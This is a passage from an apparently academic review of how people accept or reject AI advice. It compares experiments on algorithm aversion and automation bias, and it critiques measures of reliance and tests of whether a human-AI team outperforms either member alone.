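The reader of the 100 invented heart traces kept a wrong answer 11 times when the advice was correct. A reader with no dislike of algorithms could do so just as often.

One possible cause is anchoring, in which people adjust too little from their first answer. This may be why the veterinary radiologists so rarely revised their provisional answers, and why the novices in Siena did better when they saw the AI's diagnosis first.

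People also discount advice from other people. In earlier research reviewed by Logg and colleagues, people typically moved only 30% to 35% of the way towards another person's estimate, although moving halfway would usually have made them more accurate. Experts may discount advice more than others do. When 70 US national security professionals and 301 online participants made the same forecasts, the professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or an algorithm. Among those who received the algorithm's advice, the professionals were less accurate than the online participants. If the study had not included human advisers, researchers might have attributed the professionals' response to distrust of algorithms.

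Finally, a person may be unable to tell right advice from wrong. Participants who judged hotel reviews without explanations rejected 70% of the right advice that contradicted them, and they rejected wrong advice about as often. The 70% rate on its own would look like strong aversion.

Cabitza, Campagner and their colleagues have used several names for pattern 010, including detrimental algorithmic aversion, conservatism bias and self-anchoring bias. "Aversion" suggests an attitude towards algorithms, "conservatism" a reluctance to change one's mind whatever the evidence, and "self-anchoring" an attachment to one's own first answer. It is impossible to tell from the pattern alone which of these explains the decision. Their 2026 table also applies "algorithmic aversion" to pattern 101, in which the person correctly rejects wrong advice, so a count of all cases under that name would mix good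 decisions with bad ones. "Detrimental self-reliance", the name for pattern 010 in the earlier table, is safer because it describes the decision without giving a motive.

### The same advice from a person or an AI

An experimenter can test for aversion by giving everyone the same advice and telling half of them that it comes from a person and half that it comes from an AI. If people reject right advice more often when they think an AI gave it, the difference is due to the label. Other comparisons can help to identify the remaining causes:

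| Possible cause of rejections | Effect of a human label instead of an AI label | Further sign |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm aversion | Fewer rejections | Stated distrust of the AI |
| Anchoring on the first answer | No change | Fewer rejections when people see the advice before answering |
| Discounting any adviser | No change | Rejections persist when people see the advice first |
| Failure to recognise right advice | No change | People reject right and wrong advice about equally often |

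People can reject correct advice for several reasons at once. Suppose readers of the invented traces rejected correct advice 11 times when they thought it came from an AI and 7 times when they thought it came from a cardiologist. Aversion to the AI, or a preference for the cardiologist, would then account for about 4 of the 11 rejections, and the other 7 would need a different explanation. If they also rejected the cardiologist's advice 11 times, there would be no sign of aversion to the AI.

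*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) reports this kind of experiment on four tasks, with 94 to 147 online participants per task. Participants moved a slider between two possible answers, saw advice and could then move the slider again. The advice was the average answer of about 50 earlier participants, with some random changes, and everyone read that its source was 80% accurate. The table shows how often people moved the slider noticeably after seeing the advice.

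| Task | Moved after "human" advice | Moved after "AI" advice | Participants expected better performance from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating a painting to an art period | 46.0% | 52.3% | AI |
| Recognising a city in a photograph | 48.2% | 54.5% | AI |
| Detecting sarcasm in online posts | 39.8% | 34.0% | People |
| Guessing a person's income level | 41.8% | 47.5% | AI |

People responded more often to whichever source they thought was better at the task. When they did move the slider, they moved it about as far for either source. The lower response rate to AI advice on sarcasm could reflect aversion, or a sensible guess that a machine would miss it. A label changes how good people think the advice is as well as how they feel about its source, and telling everyone that the advice was 80% accurate did not remove the difference between sources.

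Labeling the advice as AI or human made a difference of only about 6 percentage points on each task. On sarcasm, people left the slider where it was in 66% of cases with AI advice and 60% with human advice. These figures include advice that agreed with the participant, so they are not rejection rates, but they suggest that most of the reluctance to move the slider had little to do with the advice coming from an algorithm.

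Vodrahalli and colleagues also tested 37 dermatologists, who decided from a photograph whether to biopsy a skin lesion. The advice came from a real AI model that was right 83% of the time. The dermatologists changed their response in 29.7% of cases when they thought the advice came from an AI and in 29.8% when they thought it came from a person. With either label, their accuracy rose from about 68% to 74%, still well below the model's. They underused good advice but showed no aversion to AI. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, and colleagues the dermatologists knew and trusted might have influenced them more than an anonymous person did.

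### Identifying aircraft with human or AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment on national security decisions. About 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Each person completed ten rounds under time pressure, with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong, and the instructions described its source as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

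People switched their answers most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst. When testing was still under way, they switched more often for the AI than for the human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect even an unfinished AI to do better than an analyst in training.

Their main result is that switching varied with people's background in AI, which they measured through knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimated that people with the least background switched after 20% of AI recommendations, those in the middle after up to 25%, and those with the most after 16%. They interpret this as aversion among people who know nothing about AI, automation bias among those who know a little, and well-judged reliance among those who know a lot.

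The switching rates alone cannot support this interpretation. A switch could correct a mistake or create one, and the rate counts both. The people with the most background also switched least, so if a low rate meant aversion, they would be the most averse group. To show that these participants relied on the AI appropriately, the researchers would have to compare how often they followed its correct and incorrect advice. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

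*What is Human in Judgment?* goes further by separating right from wrong advice. It compares 236 West Point cadets, tested in 2025, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. Using the easier rounds with AI advice, the researchers coded switching after wrong advice as automation bias and not switching after right advice as algorithm aversion.

| | General public | West Point cadets |
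|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Coded as automation bias | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Coded as algorithm aversion | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Accuracy in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |

The researchers conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias but just as averse to algorithms, and that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. However, these percentages are shares of all the rounds counted, and each error was possible in only some of them. Participants could show automation bias only when their initial answer was right and the advice was wrong, and could reject needed advice only when the reverse was true.

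The experiment recorded initial answers, but the published counts of aversion seem to have been coded without them. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and four of the nine randomly assigned conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included it. The published counts total 516, which is so close that they must include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who correctly identified an aircraft, saw the AI confirm it and kept the answer would then count as averse to algorithms, although this is pattern 111.

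A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Assume that the advice was right in half of the rounds and that people's first answers were as accurate as in practice:

| Estimate | General public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with wrong advice and a right first answer | 414 | 199 |
| Share of these coded as automation bias | 35% | 10% |
| Rounds with right advice and a wrong first answer | 382 | 59 |
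| Rounds coded as algorithm aversion | 718 | 229 |

At most 382 of the public's 718 cases and 59 of the cadets' 229 could be pattern 010. In the rest, the person would have been right from the start and had no reason to switch. The difference in automation bias, by contrast, grows, because the cadets started with more right answers and still gave up fewer of them.

The same assumptions cast doubt on the finding that the two groups were equally averse. After correct advice, the public switched in about 78 rounds and the cadets in about 29. If all these switches were corrections, the public accepted about a fifth of the correct advice they needed and the cadets about half. The cadets' figure is based on very few rounds, and both groups may have been less accurate under time pressure than in practice. But the cadets may well have been better at accepting correct advice, as the researchers originally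 predicted.

The researchers acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI. Their experiment also included advice from a human analyst, which allows a more direct test of aversion. The public switched after 12.1% of AI recommendations and 11.1% of human ones, and the cadets after 6.5% and 6.1%. Both groups switched more often after AI advice, but neither difference was statistically significant.

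## Measures of reliance and what each one misses

The same behaviour can count as over-reliance under one measure and under-reliance under another. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* covers 22 studies of appropriate reliance on AI advice and finds no consensus on how to measure it. Thirteen of the studies reported a rate of over-reliance, ten reported relative AI reliance (RAIR) and nine reported relative self-reliance (RSR). Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer.

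This section compares the measures using one of the hypothetical teams from earlier. In 100 cases, each a question with two possible answers, the person alone is right on 70, the AI on 80 and the team on 78. The cases divide into 60 of pattern 111, 10 of 000, 12 of 011, 8 of 010, 6 of 101 and 4 of 100. In the formulas, N is the number of all cases and n011 is the number with pattern 011.

| Measure | Formula | Result for the team |
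|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | (n000 + n011 + n100 + n111) / N | 86/100 = 0.86 |
| Over-reliance rate | (n000 + n100) / cases with wrong advice | 14/20 = 0.70 |
| Under-reliance rate | (n010 + n110) / cases with right advice | 8/80 = 0.10 |
| Switch fraction | (n011 + n100) / cases of initial disagreement | 16/30 = 0.53 |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | (n011 + n101) / cases of initial disagreement | 18/30 = 0.60 |
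| RAIR | n011 / (n010 + n011) | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| RSR | n101 / (n100 + n101) | 6/10 = 0.60 |

### Agreement with the AI

The agreement fraction can be calculated from just the advice and the final decision. The person already agreed with the AI in 70 of the 100 cases before seeing its advice, so they would have scored 0.70 without ever looking at it. The team's score of 0.86 is therefore weaker evidence of heavy reliance than it appears.

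The over-reliance rate, the share of wrong advice that the final decision matches, has the same weakness. The rate here is 0.70, but the person makes 10 of the AI's 20 mistakes without any help, so it would be 0.50 even if they ignored the AI completely. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) sets out the classification behind this rate. It counts pattern 000 (initial answer, advice and final decision all wrong) as over-reliance even though the AI changed nothing, and pattern 001 (only the final decision right) as appropriate reliance even though the person may simply have had second thoughts.

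Agreement can also rise when reliance does not. *More Isn't Always Better* reports an experiment in which 84 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, with advice from one, three or five AIs. Agreement rose from 0.80 with one AI to 0.85 with five, but the other four measures of reliance did not change significantly, and RSR was 0.73 in both groups. The researchers concluded that reliance had not increased. When there were several AIs, they measured agreement with the majority, which may have matched people's own answers more often than a single AI did.

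### How often people switch

The switch fraction also uses the initial decision, so it excludes agreement that existed before the advice. It doesn't measure whether a switch was right. If the team's 16 switches had been 6 corrections and 10 new mistakes, the switch fraction would still be 0.53, but the team would score 66 instead of 78.

Researchers calculate "switch fraction" in different ways. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) divides the number of switches by the number of cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. Campagner and colleagues treat the term as another name for deference strength and divide by the total number of recommendations, which gives only 0.16 for this team.

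The weight on advice has the same limitation for numerical estimates. In the earlier example, someone with a weight on advice of 0.5 lowered their guess of a man's weight from 183 pounds to 173. The new guess is more accurate if the man weighs 165 pounds and less accurate if he weighs 185. Some studies instead report the *weight of own estimate*, which is the distance between the advice and the final estimate divided by the distance between the advice and the initial estimate. This is the fraction of the gap that remains, so it is also 0.5 here. On yes-or-no questions, the weight on advice is 1 for a switch and 0 for a refusal, so its average over all disagreements is the switch fraction.

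### Separating the two errors

Accuracy with initial disagreement does account for whether the final answer was right, but it is an average of RAIR and RSR, weighted by the number of cases behind each. A large rise in one can therefore hide a large fall in the other.

This happened in another task in *More Isn't Always Better*, in which 30 people predicted incomes with advice from three AIs:

| Measure | AIs divided | AIs unanimous |
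|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| RAIR | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| RSR | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| RAIR + RSR | 1.06 | 1.11 |

Accuracy with initial disagreement barely changed, but people followed unanimous advice far more often, whether it was right or wrong. The sum of the rates at which they followed right advice and rejected wrong advice rose only slightly, so unanimity made people more compliant without making them much better at telling right advice from wrong.

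Two rates are less convenient than one when a hospital wants to rank several systems. *Explain To Decide* (2023) defines the appropriateness of reliance as the pair of values (RSR; RAIR). Campagner and colleagues describe it as a single score that is 1 if both rates are perfect and 0 otherwise. They reject that score as uninformative, but this criticism doesn't apply to the pair. Their stronger objection is that each rate uses only part of the data. The example team's RSR depends on 10 cases, so one more mistake would lower it from 0.6 to 0.5.

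### Odds ratios for automation bias and self-anchoring

Campagner and colleagues propose two ratios that use the full number of cases. The first compares the odds of giving up a right answer for wrong advice with the odds of keeping it. The second compares the odds of rejecting needed right advice with the odds of accepting it:

- **Automation bias** = n100 / (N - n100) × (N - n101) / n101
- **Self-anchoring bias** = n010 / (N - n010) × (N - n011) / n011

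For the example team, automation bias is 4/96 × 94/6 = 0.65 and self-anchoring bias is 8/92 × 88/12 = 0.64. According to the paper, a value much larger than 1 is significant evidence of bias, and a value close to or below 1 is not. By this standard the team shows neither bias, although wrong advice misled the person in 40% of the cases where it could have.

The paper also mistakenly states that automation bias equals 1 if and only if RSR is 0. The formula gives 1 when n100 equals n101, which means an RSR of 0.5. As RSR approaches 0, n101 does too, and the ratio grows without limit. The table shows the ratio for a person who faces wrong advice on 10 of 100 cases that they first got right.

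| Right answers kept | RSR | Automation-bias ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.53 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 9.79 |
| 0 | 0.0 | No finite value |

The error affects how researchers interpret results, because a score of 0.65 would be bad if 1 were the worst possible score. But if 1 means that wrong advice misleads a person half the time, it is a very lenient threshold for bias. People seldom abandon a right answer when nothing contradicts it, so someone free of automation bias should score close to 0.

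Using all N cases doesn't add the intended information either. Cases in which both members are right don't show how a person responds to wrong advice, but they still affect the ratio. With the same 4 right answers lost and 6 kept, RSR is always 0.6, but the ratio is 0.44 if the study contains only those 10 cases, 0.65 if it contains 100, and close to 0.67 if it contains thousands.

### Appropriate reliance and influence

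Campagner and colleagues also offer a single score for appropriate reliance. This is the measure, mentioned earlier, that also counts helpful shifts in confidence:

**Appropriate reliance = (n011 + n101 + n001 + n111 with higher confidence + n000 with lower confidence) / N**

The example team has 18 cases in the first three groups and 70 in which the members agreed from the start. Its score could therefore be anything from 0.18 to 0.88, depending on how many of the 70 cases had confidence move the right way. If half did, the score would be 0.53.

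*Appropriate influence* then corrects this score for chance:

**Appropriate influence = 1 - (1 - appropriate reliance) / (1 - appropriate reliance expected by chance)**

The expected value assumes that the person's decisions are independent of the AI's and confidence is equally likely to rise or fall. The paper's results imply chance levels between 0.50 and 0.56. At a chance level of 0.55, the example team would have an appropriate influence of 1 - 0.47/0.45, or about -0.04, even though the advice raised the person's score from 70 to 78.

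The chance model leaves out a third possibility, that confidence stays the same. Suppose a doctor and an AI are both right every time, and the doctor is fully confident from the start. The doctor's confidence cannot rise, so appropriate reliance is 0. The value expected by chance is 0.5, which gives an appropriate influence of -1.

The *influence index* measures something else, namely how far the person moves towards the AI:

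**Influence index = chance-corrected agreement after the advice - chance-corrected agreement before it**

Chance-corrected agreement is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. If "yes" and "no" are equally common in the example, chance predicts agreement in half of the cases. Agreement of 70% before the advice then becomes (0.70 - 0.50)/0.50 = 0.40, and 86% after it becomes 0.72, so the index is 0.72 - 0.40 = 0.32. A person who always adopted the AI's answer would score 0.60. The index measures persuasion, whether or not the AI was right.

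### Knee scans, spine X-rays and endoscopy

Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to the heart-trace data and to three other medical studies, all with a human-first protocol.

| | Knee scans | Spine X-rays | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 12 radiologists | 7 orthopaedists | 274 specialists and trainees |
| Material | 120 MRI scans | 12 X-rays | Up to 90 video clips of 15 to 20 seconds |
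| Task | Detect knee lesions | Detect fractures | Detect bowel lesions or rate the severity of colitis |
| AI | Simulated, 80% accurate | Trained model, 78% accurate | Simulated, 80% accurate |

On half of the knee scans, the radiologists saw coloured maps of the areas that mattered to the AI's diagnosis. The orthopaedists saw such maps on every X-ray. In the endoscopy study, participants watched each clip a second time with the AI's markings on it, so some of their changes may have come from the second viewing rather than the advice.

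| Measure | Knee scans | Spine X-rays | Endoscopy | Heart traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Deference strength | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Dominance strength | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Dominance orientation | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Automation bias | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 6.94 | 0.20 | 1.90 | 0.96 |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
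| Appropriate influence | -0.59 | -0.22 | -0.05 | 0.04 |
| Influence index | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

Agreement was high everywhere, mainly because two competent judges of the same case usually agree without consulting each other. On the knee scans, the radiologists were right 79% of the time before seeing any advice, and the AI was right 80% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, the two would have agreed on 0.79 × 0.80 + 0.21 × 0.20, or 67%, of the scans. The radiologists then switched to the AI's answer on another 3%, bringing the total close to the measured 71%. Agreement on the spine X-rays was similar, at 72%, but switches accounted for 19 of those percentage points.

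The odds ratios are easier to interpret as rates. When most cases follow other patterns, RSR is close to 1 / (1 + automation bias) and RAIR to 1 / (1 + self-anchoring bias). The orthopaedists accepted about 83% of the right advice they needed and resisted about 84% of the wrong advice that could have misled them. The endoscopy participants resisted 83% of such wrong advice but accepted only 34% of the right advice they needed. For the radiologists, the figures are 98% and 13%.

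#### What the knee-scan figures support

Campagner and colleagues conclude that the radiologists ignored correct advice too often, and suggest an information campaign about what the technology can do. The acceptance rate was low, but a campaign would probably achieve little. The AI was only one percentage point more accurate than the radiologists, so if they simply accepted more advice, right or wrong, their accuracy could rise from 79% to at most 80%. To gain more, they would have to recognise which advice was right.

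The paper also estimates that AI support prevents one error for every 19 knee scans. Multiplying strength by orientation gives a much smaller benefit of about 0.011 (0.06 × 0.18), or one net correction in roughly 90 scans. The paper gets 19 by dividing the average gain by the standard deviation of the readers' error rates and then applying a conversion formula from clinical trials. Readers' error rates vary far less than the outcomes of single decisions, which are either right or wrong, so dividing by their standard deviation makes a small gain look large. For endoscopy, the paper estimates one avoided error per 12 decisions, while strength times orientation gives one per 33.

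The automation-bias figure of 0.02 is doubtful too. When the researchers divided the readings by the radiologists' expertise and by whether they saw explanations, the four groups had values of 0.06, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.22. The overall value should lie within that range, but it is below all four. The influence index has a similar problem, at 0.00 overall but between 0.04 and 0.15 in the same groups. The group figures also show little automation bias and a strong tendency to reject advice, so the main finding still holds, but the overall figures exaggerate it.

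#### Influence without benefit

Campagner and colleagues take the influence index as a sign of which readers benefited most from the AI, which is risky because the readers most influenced by an AI may not be the ones it helps most. In their own X-ray results, the less confident orthopaedists had an index of 0.46, compared with 0.16 for the more confident ones. But the odds of a correct answer fell slightly among the less confident (to 0.92 times their starting value) and nearly tripled among the more confident. These estimates illustrate the problem but are very imprecise, because there were only seven readers.

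The appropriate-reliance scores are hard to compare between studies. The heart-trace experiment did not record confidence, and the paper does not list endoscopy among the studies for which it analysed confidence. The formula gives the published scores for these two studies, 0.52 and 0.51, if exactly half of the cases where the participant initially agreed with the AI count as appropriate. In the knee and spine studies, which used confidence ratings, a reconstruction from the published figures suggests that no more than about a quarter of those cases counted. Much of the gap between 0.28 and 0.51 may therefore come from the treatment of confidence. The paper's conclusion that endoscopy participants relied appropriately on the AI "in only half of the cases" seems to reflect the assumption that half of the initial agreements were appropriate more than the participants' behaviour.

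The evidence that explanations increased self-anchoring is also weak. Among knee sub-specialists, the ratio was 8.66 with explanations and 6.40 without, but the 95% ranges overlap widely (4.8 to 15.5 and 3.3 to 12.5). In the heart-trace experiment, readers who still disagreed with the AI when the explanation appeared had already rejected its diagnosis once, so we would expect a higher ratio regardless of the explanation's quality.

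### Too much reliance or poor discrimination

The example team scores below the AI, which suggests that the person should have followed the AI more. But the team's over-reliance rate is 70% and its under-reliance rate is 10%, which suggests that the person should have followed it less. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo and colleagues, resolves this contradiction between the usual measures by separating how often a person follows the AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

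The framework defines the *reliance level* as the probability that the person chooses the AI's answer when the two disagree. It then compares the team with an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers, uses all the available information correctly and picks one of the two. This gives four scores:

- **Rational baseline:** the score from always using the better member.
- **Rational benchmark:** the ideal decision-maker's score.
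- **Mis-reliant benchmark:** the best score the ideal decision-maker could reach while following the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- **Behavioural performance:** the team's actual score.

The gap between the second and third scores is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the third and fourth is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. The framework divides both losses by the difference between benchmark and baseline so that researchers can compare experiments with different possible gains.

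In the example, the baseline is 80. Suppose first that the available information always reveals who is right. The ideal decision-maker would follow the AI in 20 of the 30 disagreements and score 90. The real person followed it in 16, and someone who chose those 16 perfectly would score 86. The person therefore lost 4 points by following the AI too seldom (the reliance loss) and 8 by following it in the wrong cases (the discrimination loss). Divided by the possible gain of 10, these losses are 0.4 and 0.8.

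People rarely have perfect information. Suppose instead that they can sort the disagreements into two kinds. The AI is right in 17 of the 20 disagreements of the first kind and 3 of the 10 of the second. The best policy is to follow the AI only on the first kind.

| Points | Perfect information | Two recognisable kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Rational benchmark | 90 | 84 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | 86 | 81.2 |
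| Team | 78 | 78 |
| Reliance loss | 4 | 2.8 |
| Discrimination loss | 8 | 3.2 |

The two losses are now almost equal, although the person did nothing differently. The result depends on what the researcher thinks a person could have known. When every case is unique, as with hotel reviews, Guo and colleagues estimate an upper limit by treating each outcome as knowable, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases. They report the upper limit in their main results and find that the lower one supports the same conclusions.

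A reanalysis of three experiments included one by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The teams were more accurate than either the people or the AI alone, but explanations brought no further improvement, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely too much on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling people to trust the AI less would therefore have helped much less than showing them where it tends to fail.

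In an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even the ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from the human answers, so no human behaviour could have produced much synergy. In the third experiment, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made a prediction before seeing the AI's advice had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the advice at once, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought people's overall reliance on the AI closer to the right amount, but it doesn't seem to have helped them choose when to rely on it.

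Campagner and colleagues object that this approach ignores the rejection of wrong advice. That is true of the reliance level on its own, but the discrimination loss includes the performance lost by accepting advice that the person should have rejected. A more serious limitation is that the framework allows only a choice between two answers, so it cannot credit a team that finds a third answer or settles on a price between two estimates. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that an intervention aimed at one loss will probably affect the other.

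### Value that reliance does not measure

All of these measures assume that the person and the AI perform the same task and that the result is one decision. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that clinical work often does not fit this description.

A clinician can follow part of a recommendation, or choose which parts to follow according to how urgent the case is. An AI's prediction may also cover only a fraction of what the clinician is trying to achieve. Studies of how wrong diagnoses mislead doctors usually record only the diagnosis, but in practice a doctor with doubts might order another test or an early follow-up, and the patient could end up better off. The AI's role in an experiment may also be unrealistic. Advice that influences a doctor in a questionnaire is useless in a hospital if it appears after the doctor has ordered the treatment.

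Clinicians also use AI in ways that don't involve accepting its advice, such as using its explanations to justify a decision to colleagues. If a system saved a radiologist an hour a day in this way but changed no diagnoses, its dominance strength would be 0. It would still be useful, contrary to Campagner and colleagues' assumption that an AI is useless if users don't rely on it and it doesn't influence their decisions.

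Sivaraman and colleagues' position paper gives examples of such value but does not measure how common it is. They want researchers to keep reliance measures where these fit the task, and to test AI within the clinician's wider work. Their objection is strongest for systems that forecast risks or suggest treatments. It is weaker when a radiologist must decide whether a bone is broken, because a wrong final answer is a serious failure whatever else the AI contributed.

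### Base rates

Reliance measures, such as the influence index, also depend on how common each answer is. If 75% of the answers in the 100-case example were "no" and 25% "yes", chance agreement would be 62.5% instead of 50%, and the same 16 switches would give an index of 0.43 instead of 0.32.

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, tested a more important effect of base rates. They asked 46 online participants to diagnose fictitious patients with a common cold, influenza or dengue fever from ten symptoms. The instructions described colds as the most prevalent human disease and dengue as very rare in Europe. Everyone worked human-first through 60 cases with each of two AIs. The researchers had trained one AI on equal numbers of the three diseases and the other on data in which about 90% of cases were dengue, so it diagnosed dengue too often. They chose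 the cases so that each AI was right exactly half the time.

| | Balanced AI | Dengue-heavy AI |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| RSR | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| RAIR + RSR | 1.13 | 0.87 |

The participants accepted far less correct advice from the dengue-heavy AI, although its accuracy was the same. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that the participants noticed the systematic error and stopped relying on the AI, as in algorithm aversion. But an ordinary loss of trust should make people reject correct and incorrect advice alike, which would leave the sum near 1, whereas here it fell below 1.

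The base rates offer another explanation. An AI that overdiagnoses dengue will tend to be right when the patient does have dengue, so much of its right advice probably named a disease that participants knew to be very rare. Someone who sensibly took that rarity into account would reject such advice and have a low RAIR, but the same caution would usually be correct in a European clinic, where hardly any patients have dengue. RAIR therefore reflects how well an experiment's mix of cases matches what people have reason to expect, as well as how they treat the AI.

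The experiment also casts doubt on whether initial decisions, on which RAIR and RSR depend, are independent of the AI. As participants worked through the cases with the dengue-heavy AI, they became more likely to diagnose dengue even before they saw its advice on a new patient. With the balanced AI, such diagnoses became less common. If a participant diagnosed dengue because of the AI's advice on earlier patients, and the AI then gave the same diagnosis, neither rate would include the case.

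## Testing a team against its better member

Measures of reliance describe how a person treats advice, but testing whether a team beats both its members requires separate scores for the person, the AI and the team. Most experiments lack one of these scores. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 comparisons of people working with and without generative AI. Only 171 included a score for the AI alone, so the rest can show whether the team beat the person (augmentation) but not whether it beat both members (synergy). *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, recommends reporting all three scores wherever the same outcome applies to people, machines and teams.

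The scores must also come from the same cases. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, the team scored 32 points below the AI's general accuracy of 86%, but 4 points above the AI's accuracy on the reviews that people judged.

### The average person or the best one

"The person alone" can mean the average participant or the best one. Suppose ten radiologists average 75% alone, the AI scores 78%, and the radiologists average 80% with its help. The teams show synergy if the baseline is the average radiologist. But if the best of the ten scores 85% alone, the average team is 5 percentage points worse than that radiologist.

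The right baseline depends on what the hospital could do instead of using the team. If scans would go to whoever is on duty, the fair comparison is the average reader. If the hospital could send every scan to its best reader, the team has to beat that reader. Researchers should state their choice of baseline before they see the results, because the two can lead to opposite conclusions.

### Why the larger of two scores is too high

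Any score on a limited number of cases is partly luck, and a researcher who takes the larger of two scores tends to pick the luckier one. If a member's true accuracy is *p* and the test has *n* cases, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 - p)/n). For two independent members with the same true accuracy, the larger score is too high by an average of about

**Standard error / √π, or 0.56 × standard error**

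The table applies this to two members who are both truly right 75% of the time.

| Cases in the test | Standard error of each score | Average excess of the larger score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.7 points | 5.5 points |
| 100 | 4.3 points | 2.4 points |
| 500 | 1.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 0.8 points |

The error makes the team look worse than it is compared with its better member. If both members had a true accuracy of 75% and the team had 77%, the team would on average score slightly lower on a 100-case test than whichever member scored higher.

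The excess almost disappears when one member is clearly better. With true accuracies of 70% and 80%, it is about 0.1 points on 100 cases. It is also smaller when both members find the same cases hard, because their scores then rise and fall together. It grows with the number of candidates. The best of ten equally accurate people would score 6.7 points too high on average, which is another reason to be cautious about using the best person as a baseline.

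A researcher can avoid the problem by identifying the better member on one set of cases and measuring everyone on another. Alternatively, the researcher can test the team against the person and against the AI separately, and claim synergy only if the team significantly beats both. This keeps the risk of a false claim at or below the usual 5%, but detecting a small synergy takes more data.

### When researchers set the AI's accuracy

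Researchers often write the AI's answers themselves, or choose cases it frequently gets wrong, so that there are enough errors to study how people respond to them. This is reasonable in a study of reliance, but it means the researchers set the AI's accuracy, which is one of the baselines for judging the team.

Suppose that people with advice end up right in 90% of the cases where the AI is right and 30% of those where it is wrong:

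| AI's accuracy in the experiment | Team's accuracy | Team compared with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 10 points above |
| 75% | 75% | Equal |
| 90% | 84% | 6 points below |

People's responses to right advice and to wrong advice are the same across all three rows, yet the team wins, ties or loses depending on the mix of cases. A test of synergy therefore needs a real AI working on a representative set of cases. If that is impossible, researchers can report the team's accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, so that others can recalculate the result for a realistic AI. The recalculation is approximate, since people may trust an AI more if it makes fewer mistakes.

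### A puzzle study with single users and groups

Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, gave 46 master's students 19 logic puzzles with four possible answers each. A simulated chatbot answered 13 of the puzzles correctly (68.4%). Its first nine answers were all correct, to build trust. Every student first answered alone. Then 22 consulted the chatbot on their own, and the others worked in groups of four. Some groups discussed each puzzle before seeing the chatbot's answer, and others saw its answer first.

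| | Final accuracy | Lead over the AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single users | 69.1% | 0.7 points | 0.756 |
| Groups that discussed first | 75.0% | 6.6 points | 0.300 |
| Groups that saw the AI's answer first | 78.9% | 10.5 points | 0.109 |

All three did better than the AI, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Natali and colleagues say this may be an example of "Kasparov's law", the chess champion Garry Kasparov's idea that ordinary players with a machine and a good process can beat a strong machine alone, but that larger studies must confirm it.

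The study was much too small to settle the question. The published tests treat each answer as a separate observation, with 76 answers from the groups that discussed first and 57 from the others. At 19 puzzles per group, that makes four groups and three groups, or seven in total, although the paper reports six. Even if all answers were independent, detecting a true lead of 6.6 points with 80% probability would take about 375 answers, or 20 groups. Answers from the same group are probably not independent, so the study would have needed even more.

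The paper also concludes that discussion with peers is "the most powerful booster of human performance", but its error counts do not support this. In the groups that discussed first, combining the members' individual answers gave 38 errors in 76. Discussion reduced the errors by 6, to 32, and the step with the AI reduced them by another 13, to 19, though students could also keep talking while they considered the AI's answer.

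### The meta-analysis of 2020 to 2023

Combining many experiments can overcome the small size of each. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 effects from 106 experiments that each reported scores for the person, the AI and the team. The studies appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, before most research on today's language models, so the results mainly describe earlier AI systems. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

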